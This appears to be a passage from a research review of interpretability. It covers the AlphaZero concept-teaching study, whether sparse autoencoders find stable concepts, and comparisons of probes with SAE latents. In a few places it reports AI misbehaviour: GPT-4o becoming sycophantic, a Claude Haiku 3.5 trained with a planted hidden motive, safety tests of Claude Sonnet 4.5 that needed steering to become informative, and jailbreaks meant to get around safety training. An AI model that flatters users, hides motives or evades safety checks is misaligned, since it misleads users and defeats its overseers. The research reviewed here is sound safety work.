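In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that different networks converge on similar representations as they grow because they are all modelling the same world. If it is true, an explanation of one network should help with others, but the networks' concepts could still differ from people's. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, think the gap between human and machine concepts will probably widen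 as machines become superhuman, even though it may have seemed to narrow while machines were catching up with people.

Chess is a good place to look for such a gap, because programs have beaten the best human players for decades and people have recorded chess concepts in great detail. Two studies point in different directions. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Yet researchers reported in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) that they could accurately predict many human chess concepts from its activations. Nothing in its training rewarded it for playing like a person, so those concepts must have been useful for playing well.

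Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper ones. The drop shows that familiar concepts became harder to find in the deeper layers. They describe the deeper representations as "alien", but the drop doesn't show that unfamiliar concepts replaced the familiar ones. The network may discard information about the centre once it has used it to choose a move, or store it in a form that the detection method misses.

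### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) took a more direct approach in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They found unfamiliar concepts in AlphaZero and tried to teach them to some of the best chess players in the world.

The researchers began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, chose different moves. AlphaZero combines a network with a search through possible continuations, so they could compare the line it chose with worse lines it had considered. They looked for a direction, with as few non-zero weights as possible, along which the chosen line scored higher at each step. Suppose the activations along the chosen line are (3, 1) and then (4, 0), and those along a worse line are (1, 1) and then (2, 0). The direction (1, 0) separates the two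 lines at both steps using only the first number. For plans that work by avoiding something, they looked for a direction along which the chosen line scored lower.

This produced many candidates, which Schut and colleagues filtered in two stages. They first checked whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept from examples. They used a version that chose the same move as the final one in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then checked whether they could rebuild each concept's direction more accurately from the activations for AlphaZero's games than from those for human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 2% of the original set.

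The human students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
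|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and did worse on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked the opponent to move a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king just enough for a queen sacrifice to work several moves later. Chess players have words for all these ideas, but the grandmaster hadn't thought of combining them here. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what this puzzle has in common with others for the same concept, and that their descriptions may not fully capture the concepts. So the grandmasters may have learned something that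 neither they nor the researchers could name.

The study was small and had no comparison group, so some of the improvement might come from a general lesson, such as "look for strange moves", rather than from the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues consider this possibility but think players at this level are less susceptible to it. A second group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped to settle the question. The researchers made that comparison with the AI student, which learned more from the concept's positions than from random ones. But training on the concept's positions also improved its results more when it was tested on random positions, so the selected positions may partly have been better lessons in general.

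Even if the grandmasters did learn the concepts, we can't use 8 out of 13 to estimate how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers had kept only concepts that an AI could learn quickly from examples. The study is decent evidence that the world's best players can learn some concepts nobody had written down, but it doesn't show whether weaker players could learn them too.

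### New words for machine concepts

Examples are a slow way to communicate. A grandmaster who has learned one of these concepts still has to set up a board to discuss it with a colleague. Hewitt and colleagues propose that people coin words for such concepts, as they do for other things they often need to discuss. They also hope that new words will make researchers less likely to assume that networks use human concepts. If a neuron responds to something like sentiment, calling it "sentiment" suggests that the network's concept is the same as ours, while a new word would leave that question open.

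They tried a simple version on Gemma, a Google language model. They added a new word to its vocabulary and trained only the list of numbers representing it. The training data paired prompts containing the word with a better and a worse response. Two of the words communicated human concepts to the model. In one test, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20% chance of finding the right number. A new word for "diverse" raised its chances substantially.

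The third word went in the other direction and was supposed to mean "good" in Gemma's sense. Gemma scored its own responses to a set of instructions, and the researchers trained the word on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. Gemma wrote an effusive recipe when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good", and refused to give one when asked for a recipe that was extremely "not good". Across 50 samples of each kind, Gemma gave the "good" responses an average score of 3.8 out of 5 and the "not good" responses 3.2.

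That is a modest difference, and the concept did not need a new word, because the researchers could explain in plain English that the word produced rich language and avoided refusals. They accept that a long description in ordinary words may be possible for any concept, but argue that people need short words to think and talk efficiently, much as they would struggle without the word "house". But a word can be convenient without being understood, since someone could use Gemma's "good" in a prompt and get better answers with no idea what it means.

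NLAs offer some evidence on how much of a model's activations existing words can describe. Their English descriptions were enough to reconstruct most of the variance in those activations. The remaining variance might include concepts that English can't express, but it might equally be detail that the verbalizer left out or that the reconstructor failed to use.

### The conjecture that people could understand everything

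Ayonrinde and Jaburi oppose the idea of permanent opacity with a conjecture they call explanatory optimism. They think that a network which generalises contains an explanation of its own behaviour, in the steps it goes through, and that researchers can extract it. In the strong version, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of such a system. In the weak version, they can understand most of it. The conjecture would be false if there were a large number of "alien concepts", which matter to the network's behaviour but which nobody could ever translate into human terms.

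Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no arguments that the conjecture is true. They say that even the weak version is necessary for mechanistic interpretability to succeed, and they invite others to prove or refute it. Nobody could do either at present, because the conjecture covers only systems within "some explanatory complexity class", which they leave undefined. A supporter could say that any incomprehensible network belongs to a different class. In the chess study, people could apparently learn some concepts that were new to them, which removes one reason for pessimism, but the study included only concepts that had already passed a test of teachability.

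The strong version of the conjecture also allows people as much time as they need, along with good explanations and tools for thinking, so it could be true even if models stay opaque in practice. If a team needed 50 years to understand a model that its developer replaced after six months, the model would still be opaque to everyone who had to decide whether to use it.

### How little researchers have explained

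The coverage argument rests on estimates of how much is currently understood, such as Hilton's figure of less than 0.01%, and not on claims about what is possible in principle. Studying one task in Chinchilla took months, and repeating that work for everything a leading model can do would take more time than anyone has.

Any such percentage depends on what researchers count, and even covering every part might not be enough to understand the whole. Hewitt and colleagues point out that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which usually has only about 300 neurons, but still lack a satisfactory understanding of how the worm works.

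Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, uses biology to make the opposite point. He argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they ought to be much easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on understanding. "Built" is too generous, because people designed the training procedure but not what the network learned, but the comparison is otherwise good. Researchers can run the same network twice under exactly the same conditions, or change one connection and nothing else, and a biologist can't do either with a worm. Potts doesn't support the field uncritically, and he later criticised Cammarata's essay. His general reply to the sceptics is that they may be right about current methods, and that this is a reason to look for better ones.

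He also rejects the complaint that interpretability never leads to improvements. His examples include a 2013 method for studying image classifiers, which its inventors used to build a better classifier, and a type of attention circuit whose discovery led to better language model designs. Each success required understanding one mechanism, and low coverage didn't prevent it.

Potts concedes more on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company corrected it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody identified a circuit or found a warning sign in the activations. In August 2025 Potts felt he still had no success story. There are now at least two candidates: the steering that made safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 informative again, and the NLA that led researchers to the cause of the Russian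 replies. In both cases, the researchers knew roughly what problem they were trying to solve. Low coverage matters much more when someone wants to know whether a model has a fault that nobody suspects.

For some decisions, the relevant comparison is between a network and a person. Søgaard imagines a doctor whose past patients with sleep apnoea all happened to have bushy eyebrows, and who may now be diagnosing the condition partly by eyebrows without realising it. Nobody can inspect her reasoning or replay her career, but an investigator could record every number in a network and test whether eyebrows changed its answer. In this respect, the network is less opaque than the doctor. This is less reassuring when a model does things no person can do, because there is no human alternative.

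### If AI systems did the reading

AI systems already do much of the interpreting. They described the neurons in Goodfire's study, and an NLA's verbalizer is a copy of the model it describes. This weakens the coverage argument most, because that argument is largely about a shortage of labour. A study that took people months might take a day with many agents, although they would still need a great deal of computing power.

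Unfamiliar concepts might also be less of a problem. In the chess study, the AI student went through a small set of examples 50 times and reached a level that would otherwise have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of training by self-play. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, so it may have been unusually well prepared. But AI companies could make a similar reader for every model from the model itself. The difficulty would return when the reader had to explain its findings to a person.

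Part of the compression argument still holds when the reader is an AI system. The limit on how much people can keep in mind doesn't apply to a system that can work with thousands of rules at once. But some behaviour may have no accurate description much shorter than the model itself, and that would be a problem for any reader. The quickest way to find out what the model would do in an unusual situation might then be to run it in that situation, and neither people nor AI systems can test every such situation.

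A person who relies on an AI reader also has to decide whether to believe it. Anyone can understand "This model isn't trying to deceive you", but it doesn't explain anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare predictions without explanations to the words of an oracle, which people can believe only for outside reasons, such as a good track record. To build one, researchers need to test the reader on models whose faults they already know, such as the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the planted motive. AI agents with an NLA usually missed that motive when they had no access to the training data.

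## Is there one correct set of concepts to find?

If a network had one correct list of concepts, people could use it to check findings from either humans or AI systems. Many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would find such a list. Tests so far suggest that some of what SAEs find is stable, while the rest depends on the length of the list, the number of latents that may be active at once, and chance.

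### How sparsity can favour the wrong list

Suppose a model uses two concepts, "animal" and "dog", and stores the strength of each as one number. Every dog is an animal, so a dog produces the activation (1, 1) and any other animal produces (1, 0). At least two lists of latents can rebuild both activations perfectly:

| List | Directions | Active for a dog | Active for another animal |
|---|---|---|---|
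| "animal" and "dog" | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | both | "animal" |
| "animal that isn't a dog" and "dog" | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | "dog" | "animal that isn't a dog" |

The second list is easy for an SAE to learn. An encoder row of (1, −1) gives 1 for a horse and 0 for a dog, which is all that the latent for "animal that isn't a dog" needs. If a quarter of the animals in the data are dogs, the first list uses 1.25 active latents per animal on average and the second uses 1. Both have zero error, so training that rewards sparsity favours the second list, although the model uses the concepts in the first. (An L1 penalty has the same effect. With directions of length 1, the strengths for a dog add up to 2 under the first list and 1.41 under the second.)

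Someone looking at examples for the first latent in the second list would see horses, fish and birds, and would probably label it "animal". If they used it to find texts about animals, they would miss the ones about dogs. Researchers call this absorption, because the "dog" latent has absorbed the information that a dog is an animal. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) mention a real case in which a latent for words beginning with L may stay inactive on "lion" because "lion" has its own latent.

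In a related problem called splitting, several narrow latents replace a broad one as the list gets longer. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger SAE, it became three latents, for letters, digits and encoded text.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, followed one broad concept, "begins with the letter a", through SAEs of different sizes. They trained the SAEs on a model that turns whole texts into lists of numbers for search and comparison. For each size, the table shows how often the best latent for "a" was active on words with four particular beginnings:

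| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle row, "ab", "ap" and "as" had their own latents and "ah" did not, so the latent for "a" failed exactly where a narrower latent existed. In the largest SAE, the broad latent worked again, alongside narrow ones for all four beginnings. The largest SAE could also use 128 latents at once, compared with 32 for the two smaller ones. When Peng and colleagues raised the smaller SAEs' limit to 128, the dip disappeared. In this case, at least, the list was wrong because the limit on active latents was too strict, and researchers can change that limit.

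### Longer and shorter lists

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, it is complete, and its units can't be divided further. They tested whether SAEs meet the last two requirements, mostly on one layer of GPT-2 with SAEs of 768 to 98,304 latents.

One test for completeness is to add latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If a latent repeats something the smaller SAE already has, adding it makes the reconstruction worse, because the same information counts twice. If it contains something new, the reconstruction improves. The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 that resembled nothing in the SAE with 768, including one for the phrase "make sure", so the smaller SAE was missing some concepts entirely.

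To test whether the latents could be divided into simpler parts, researchers trained a second SAE on the directions of the first. It had to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions by combining about four from a set of 2,304. The direction for "Einstein" came out as a mixture of science, famous people, space, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, a judge model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

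The second test is less convincing than the first. The parts explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, which leaves much of what makes each latent distinct unexplained. And a direction that can be split into "scientist" and "German" might still function as a single unit in the model if later layers use it as a whole.

Peng and colleagues found more agreement between SAEs of different sizes. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models, using 90 million texts. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger one. A match meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which activations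 vary most, the overlap never exceeded 15%.

They explain this with what they call the recovery principle. A short list contains the most common true concepts and blends of some others, and a longer list keeps those common concepts and separates more of the blends. For example, one latent in the SAE with 4,096 latents combined the Transformers films, electrical transformers and mathematical transformations, while the largest SAE had a separate latent for each.

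The two studies' results may differ partly because the researchers set sparsity differently. Leask and colleagues used the same sparsity penalty for every size of GPT-2 SAE, while Peng and colleagues let longer lists use more latents at once. The models also differ, and nobody has yet repeated the 2026 tests on the residual stream of a model that writes text. Even in the favourable results, about 30% of the directions in a fairly short list were missing from at least one longer list.

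### The same data with a different random start

An SAE begins with random weights, and if there is one correct list of concepts to find, those starting weights shouldn't much affect the result. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small research model. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then matched each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other so that the total similarity was as high as possible. They counted a pair as shared if the two encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and the two decoder directions did too.

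The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents were easy to describe, so a clear description is poor evidence that another training run would produce the same latent.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. A typical latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though their matching rule was easier to satisfy because it compared only decoder directions. About 52% of the latents reappeared in nearly every run and about 10% in almost none. The unstable latents activated less often on average and were more likely to respond to word fragments or punctuation. Removing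 them did much less damage to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for their rarity.

More training shrank the unstable group, but it levelled off at about 8%. Too little data can also cause a lot of instability. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, the share of closely matched latents rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to its final quality at 5 million.

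Individual unstable latents rarely matched across runs, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each run learns a different set of axes for this region.

They tested the idea on artificial activations built from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty were in general position, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs found the 80 almost perfectly in every run. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, and the SAEs often got their directions wrong. This shows that crowding into a small region is enough to produce unstable latents, though it doesn't show that every unstable latent in GPT-2 has this cause. The shared subspace in GPT-2 was also large, with an effective size of about 60% of the available dimensions, so knowing that the latents lie in it only modestly narrows their possible directions.

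A stable list can also be wrong. SAEs with an L1 penalty were the most reproducible in both studies, and Gerasimov and colleagues found almost no unstable latents in them. But in the dog example, an L1 penalty would push every run towards the same wrong list. The L1 SAEs also reconstructed GPT-2's activations less accurately than the less stable TopK SAEs.

### One very large direction

Some of the instability comes from massive activations, a simple cause that researchers can remove. These are a few numbers in the residual stream that become enormous on certain tokens in many language models. They help the attention layers, but they can also make almost all the variation in a layer lie along a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models.

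An SAE can reconstruct a large activation along one direction in many ways. Suppose the activation is (10, 0). A single latent with direction (1, 0) and strength 10 reconstructs it. So do two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with a strength of about 8.33, because their second components cancel. There are infinitely many such pairs, and a TopK SAE's reconstruction loss is the same for all of them, as long as the number of active latents stays within its limit.

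Switching off one of the two latents changes the reconstruction from (10, 0) to (5, 6.7) or (5, −6.7). The second number should be zero, so this large error makes the latent look very important. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much damage switching them off caused, and 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 expected among 50 latents chosen at random.

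This is compatible with the finding that unstable latents matter little, because the problem is concentrated at the very top of the ranking. Across all latents, importance and reproducibility had a weak positive correlation in every model. But researchers who trace circuits often start at the top, so they could easily study latents that exist only in one run.

The repair is to remove the large direction before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 latents that reappeared in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. A penalty on total strength had a similar effect in GPT-2, because it favors the single latent, which needs a strength of 10, over the pair, which needs 16.7. But even the repaired SAEs shared only 44% to 68% of all their latents. Massive activations explain why some of the most prominent latents are unreliable, but most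 of the disagreement between runs has another cause.

They also masked reconstruction errors. One SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the large direction, where most of the concepts would be.

### How well random directions do

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked how much an SAE's success depends on learning the right directions. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, along with three kinds of restricted SAE. In the first, the decoder directions were random and never changed. In the second, the encoder directions were random, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each latent. In the third, the decoder directions could move a little, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

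The handicapped SAEs did nearly as well as the ordinary ones:

| Test | Handicapped | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding a known concept with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

An SAE could therefore pass all four tests without having found the model's own concepts. But the result doesn't show that ordinary SAEs fail to find them, because the restricted SAEs still learned a good deal. An SAE with random decoder directions can learn when to use each one. If each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, it can still turn by up to 37 degrees. With over 70,000 latents, some will start near a useful direction and can move towards it.

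Reproducibility is harder to achieve by luck. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which hasn't learned any concepts. Automatic descriptions could still score highly, but the stable group of latents collapsed. So the latents that keep reappearing in the trained GPT-2 reflect something the model learned, even if they aren't exactly the units it uses.

### Days on a circle and concepts within concepts

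So far, each true concept has been a single direction. Some concepts seem to need more room. In several language models, the activations for the days of the week lie roughly on a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. In an idealised version, day number $t$, counting from Monday as 0, has the activation

$$h(t) = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{7}\right)$$

which puts Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97). A probe for Monday with the direction (1, 0) gives 1 for Monday and 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday. It measures closeness to Monday but can't tell Tuesday from Sunday. A direction tilted by 15 degrees would give each day a different reading, but it would put Sunday between Tuesday and Wednesday.

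An SAE could describe this circle with four latents pointing east, north, west and south, combined in different proportions for different days. It could also use seven latents, one for each day. The four directions would work just as well if they were all rotated by the same angle, and this kind of freedom makes latents differ between runs. The seven-latent version needs only one active latent per day, so sparsity favours it, but a list of seven separate days doesn't show that they form a cycle.

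In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) call the first solution "capture" and the second "tiling". They found curved arrangements in Llama 3.1 8B for days, ages, temperatures and colours. When they moved an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the model's predictions also changed gradually, so the model uses at least some of this structure.

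They then built artificial activations from known shapes and trained SAEs on them. With about four active latents, a small group of latents covered each shape well. With fewer, the shape was split among unrelated latents, and with many more, it was spread over many redundant ones. On real models, they report that SAEs usually mix capture and tiling, which makes the shape hard to see in any single latent. In the artificial data, they could recover the shapes by grouping latents by which ones tended to be active together or to exclude each other.

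Peng and colleagues dispute that curves are evidence against a list of simple concepts. If "Monday" and "Tuesday" are separate directions that are often partly active together, the activations will trace a curve between them. The team rebuilt curved arrangements of dates and colours from small sets of latents. Both accounts fit the same activations, so whether to count the week as one concept or seven may depend on the purpose. Counting seven makes it easier to find texts about Mondays, while counting one better explains how a model works out which day comes three days after Friday.

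In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) set out criteria for a good concept hierarchy. For example, whenever "tennis racket" is active, "tennis" should be active too, and stronger evidence for the racket should go with stronger evidence for tennis. They tested several SAE designs, including some meant to learn hierarchies, on images. The latents generally offered a reasonable basis for a hierarchy, but absorption damaged it throughout. Sometimes the narrow latent switched the broad one off, and sometimes it only weakened it, so that stronger evidence of a racket lowered the activation of "tennis".

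In the text-embedding models, by contrast, both broad and narrow concepts were easiest to find in the two largest SAEs. For example, one chain of concepts ran from music to jazz to John Coltrane. Larger lists with more active latents might therefore fix the problem for images too, but testing this would require training them.

### When theory allows only one list

Mathematicians have studied when a list of directions can be recovered from sparse mixtures of them. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, note that the classical results typically assume that concepts occur independently and that their directions overlap only slightly. The first assumption is false for concepts like "dog" and "animal", which tend to occur together.

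Peng and colleagues prove a broader result. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most $K$ concept directions, that these directions are distinct enough for each concept's strength to be recovered, and that every combination of $K$ concepts occurs with a wide range of strengths. Then no other list with the same number of directions can describe every activation using at most $K$ of them at a time. No list of any length can describe every activation using fewer than $K$ at a time, and a shorter list needs at least $2K$ for some inputs.

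They also prove a version for families such as "animal" and "dog". If a family is common enough, a long enough list with the right limit on active latents will include one latent that is active for the whole family and one for each member. This doesn't contradict the example at the start, because the theorem requires the strengths to vary. In the example, every dog had the activation (1, 1). If some dogs had the activation (1, 2), the wrong list could no longer rebuild them all, because (1, 2) is two units of (1, 1) minus one unit of (1, 0), and an SAE's latents can't be negative.

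These theorems show that a unique list is possible under fairly natural conditions, but not that real models meet those conditions. The first condition, that activations are exact sums of a few directions, is the linear representation hypothesis itself. Even if there is a best list, training may fail to find it. Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on part of the data will eventually match one trained on all of it, but one of their four assumptions is that all the best solutions contain the same features, which anyone who doubts that there is a single correct list would reject.

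### When theory allows many explanations

Other results concern explanations of what a network computes, for which a list of concepts is only the starting point. Consider a small network with two inputs, $A$ and $B$, each 0 or 1, that should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(A + B), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(A + B - 1), \qquad \text{output} = h_1 - 2h_2$$

One person might say the network counts the inputs that are on and subtracts 2 if both are. Another might say it checks whether at least one input is on and cancels the result if both are. A third might say it works out whether the sum of the inputs is odd. All three descriptions give the correct output for every possible input, but they use different concepts.

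Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this problem in networks that compute logical functions and are small enough that the researchers could list every candidate explanation and test it by the field's usual standards. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, several interpretations of the same circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network. One algorithm could also match different parts of the network. These networks have only a few possible inputs on which an explanation could fail. More of the alternatives might fail in a large model, which has many more inputs, but nobody can list every candidate explanation for a model that size.

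*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proved a more general result about causal abstraction, a common way of testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers look for a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. They then change a variable in the algorithm, make the matching change in the network, and check whether the two still give the same output. If they always do, the network counts as implementing the algorithm.

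Sutter and colleagues showed that if the map can be any function, practically any network can match any algorithm. Their main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that changing a layer's activation can produce any of the possible outputs. Under the first assumption, a flexible enough map can identify the input from the activation and compute the algorithm's variables itself, so the network doesn't need to compute them. Under the second, the map can also find an activation that leads to whatever output the algorithm requires.

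They demonstrated this with language models that had random weights and couldn't correctly complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". With a sufficiently flexible map, the models matched the algorithm for this task in 100% of the tests.

### Restricting, predicting or accepting several lists

Researchers can respond by restricting the map, for example by requiring each variable to be a direction. An untrained network will then usually fail the test. But this restriction assumes part of the answer, because a concept laid out on a circle might fail too. Researchers would need independent evidence about which maps are reasonable. The rest of the network is one source of evidence, since a later layer can only use information that its weights can extract.

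A second reply is to require the map to make correct predictions about inputs and interventions that were not used to fit it. This would catch a map that had memorised its examples, but not one that had learned to do the task itself. Researchers should therefore also fit the same kind of map to an untrained network and compare the results.

Others don't insist on one correct answer. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's latents as a useful way of dividing up the activations, and Leask and colleagues advise trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may be good enough if it lets people predict and change what a network does. This is sensible advice for many tasks, but it helps less if someone wants to be sure that a model has no concept of deceiving its users, because a concept missing from one useful list could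 appear in another.

### Tests with known answers

Real models alone can't settle the question, because nobody has the true list of concepts to compare with. Artificial data can be built from a known list, but early results are mixed. Korznikov and colleagues made activations of 100 numbers each from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave four SAE designs the correct number of directions and sparsity. When all the directions were equally common, a TopK SAE found 99.9% of them. The other three designs found almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK found 43% and the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

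The test was harsh, because its 20 active concepts in 100 dimensions were more crowded than the 80 to 320 active latents in 2,304 dimensions that the same researchers allowed for Gemma. But TopK's success in the first version shows that the information was recoverable. The second result also fits the recovery principle, which says that common concepts are recovered first. If that holds for real models, an SAE will tend to miss rare concepts, which may include the dangerous ones.

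All these artificial activations are sums of fixed directions or shapes, so they satisfy the assumptions people want to test. A stricter test would use a working network whose concepts are known because somebody translated a program into its weights. The program should include nested concepts, a cycle such as the days of the week, and some variables that matter only rarely. Researchers who didn't know the program would try to recover it using SAEs, weight decomposition and single neurons. If all the methods found the program's variables, and found nothing similar in a network with random weights, their agreement on a trained language model would be good evidence that the model has one set of concepts to find. Two teams might instead describe the same language model with lists of concepts that had little in common, even after allowing for rotated axes and blended concepts. If both lists predicted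 the results of new experiments equally well, that would be evidence against a single correct set.

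## Do the concepts found predict and control what a model does?

Most people want a list of a network's concepts for what it can tell them about the network's behaviour. Until 2025, researchers mostly judged SAEs by how well they reconstructed activations and how easily someone could label their latents. Several groups have since compared SAEs with simple methods on practical tasks, and the simple methods have usually performed better. Work from 2026 suggests that SAEs did worse in some of these comparisons because of bad labels and badly chosen latents, which researchers can correct.

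### Why a convincing label is weak evidence

People who label a latent normally start from the passages that activate it most, but those passages don't show how often the label is wrong for weaker activations or how many matching passages the latent misses. Suppose the top 20 passages are all about baseball, so the latent is labeled "baseball". If the latent is active on 1,000 passages, only 400 of them about baseball, and the collection contains 2,000 passages about baseball, then the label is wrong for 60% of the passages where the latent is active, and the latent misses 80% of the passages about baseball.

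Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a latent in a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B that picked out Italian places almost perfectly, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another latent seemed to detect living rooms, because it could tell whether an English sentence contained the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the latent wasn't active on the French phrase at all.

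A label can also fit every example and still mislead, because the model may not use the latent for the behaviour the label suggests. Reading more examples won't reveal this, so researchers have to change the latent and see whether that behaviour changes.

Researchers found such illusions years before SAEs became popular for interpreting language models. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues studied methods that highlight the parts of an image that matter to a classifier. Some of these methods produced much the same pictures after the researchers replaced the classifier's weights with random ones. The study of BERT in which directions seemed to change meaning from one collection of texts to another dates from 2021.

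Average scores for labels can hide these problems. In one common test, from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a judge model reads a label and predicts which of 14 passages activate the latent. Ten of the passages are random text, so a judge that always answered "no" would be right about 71% of the time. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured a score of 84% for a widely used SAE.

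The average score also counts every latent equally, however often it is active. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a hypothetical extreme case in which most of an SAE's latents each respond to one particular pair of words, while a few thousand uninterpretable latents account for nearly all of the reconstruction of activations. The average score would be excellent, but most of the latents active on a typical token would be uninterpretable. The researchers recommend giving more weight to latents that are active more often.

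### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025, the same DeepMind team published results that helped persuade it to cut back its work on SAEs. The task was to detect whether a user wanted help with something harmful, using activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training examples mixed harmful requests with ordinary ones. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, text meant to get around a model's safety training. Some harmless requests were made to look harmful, for instance by asking how many words a dangerous instruction contained. Another 3,850 examples, which came from different sources and used different disguises, tested each detector on unfamiliar inputs.

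The rival method, an ordinary linear probe, had an AUC of 1.0 on the training examples and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. No single SAE latent could fit even the training examples. A probe on about 20 latents did well on familiar inputs but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had expected the opposite, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training set. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

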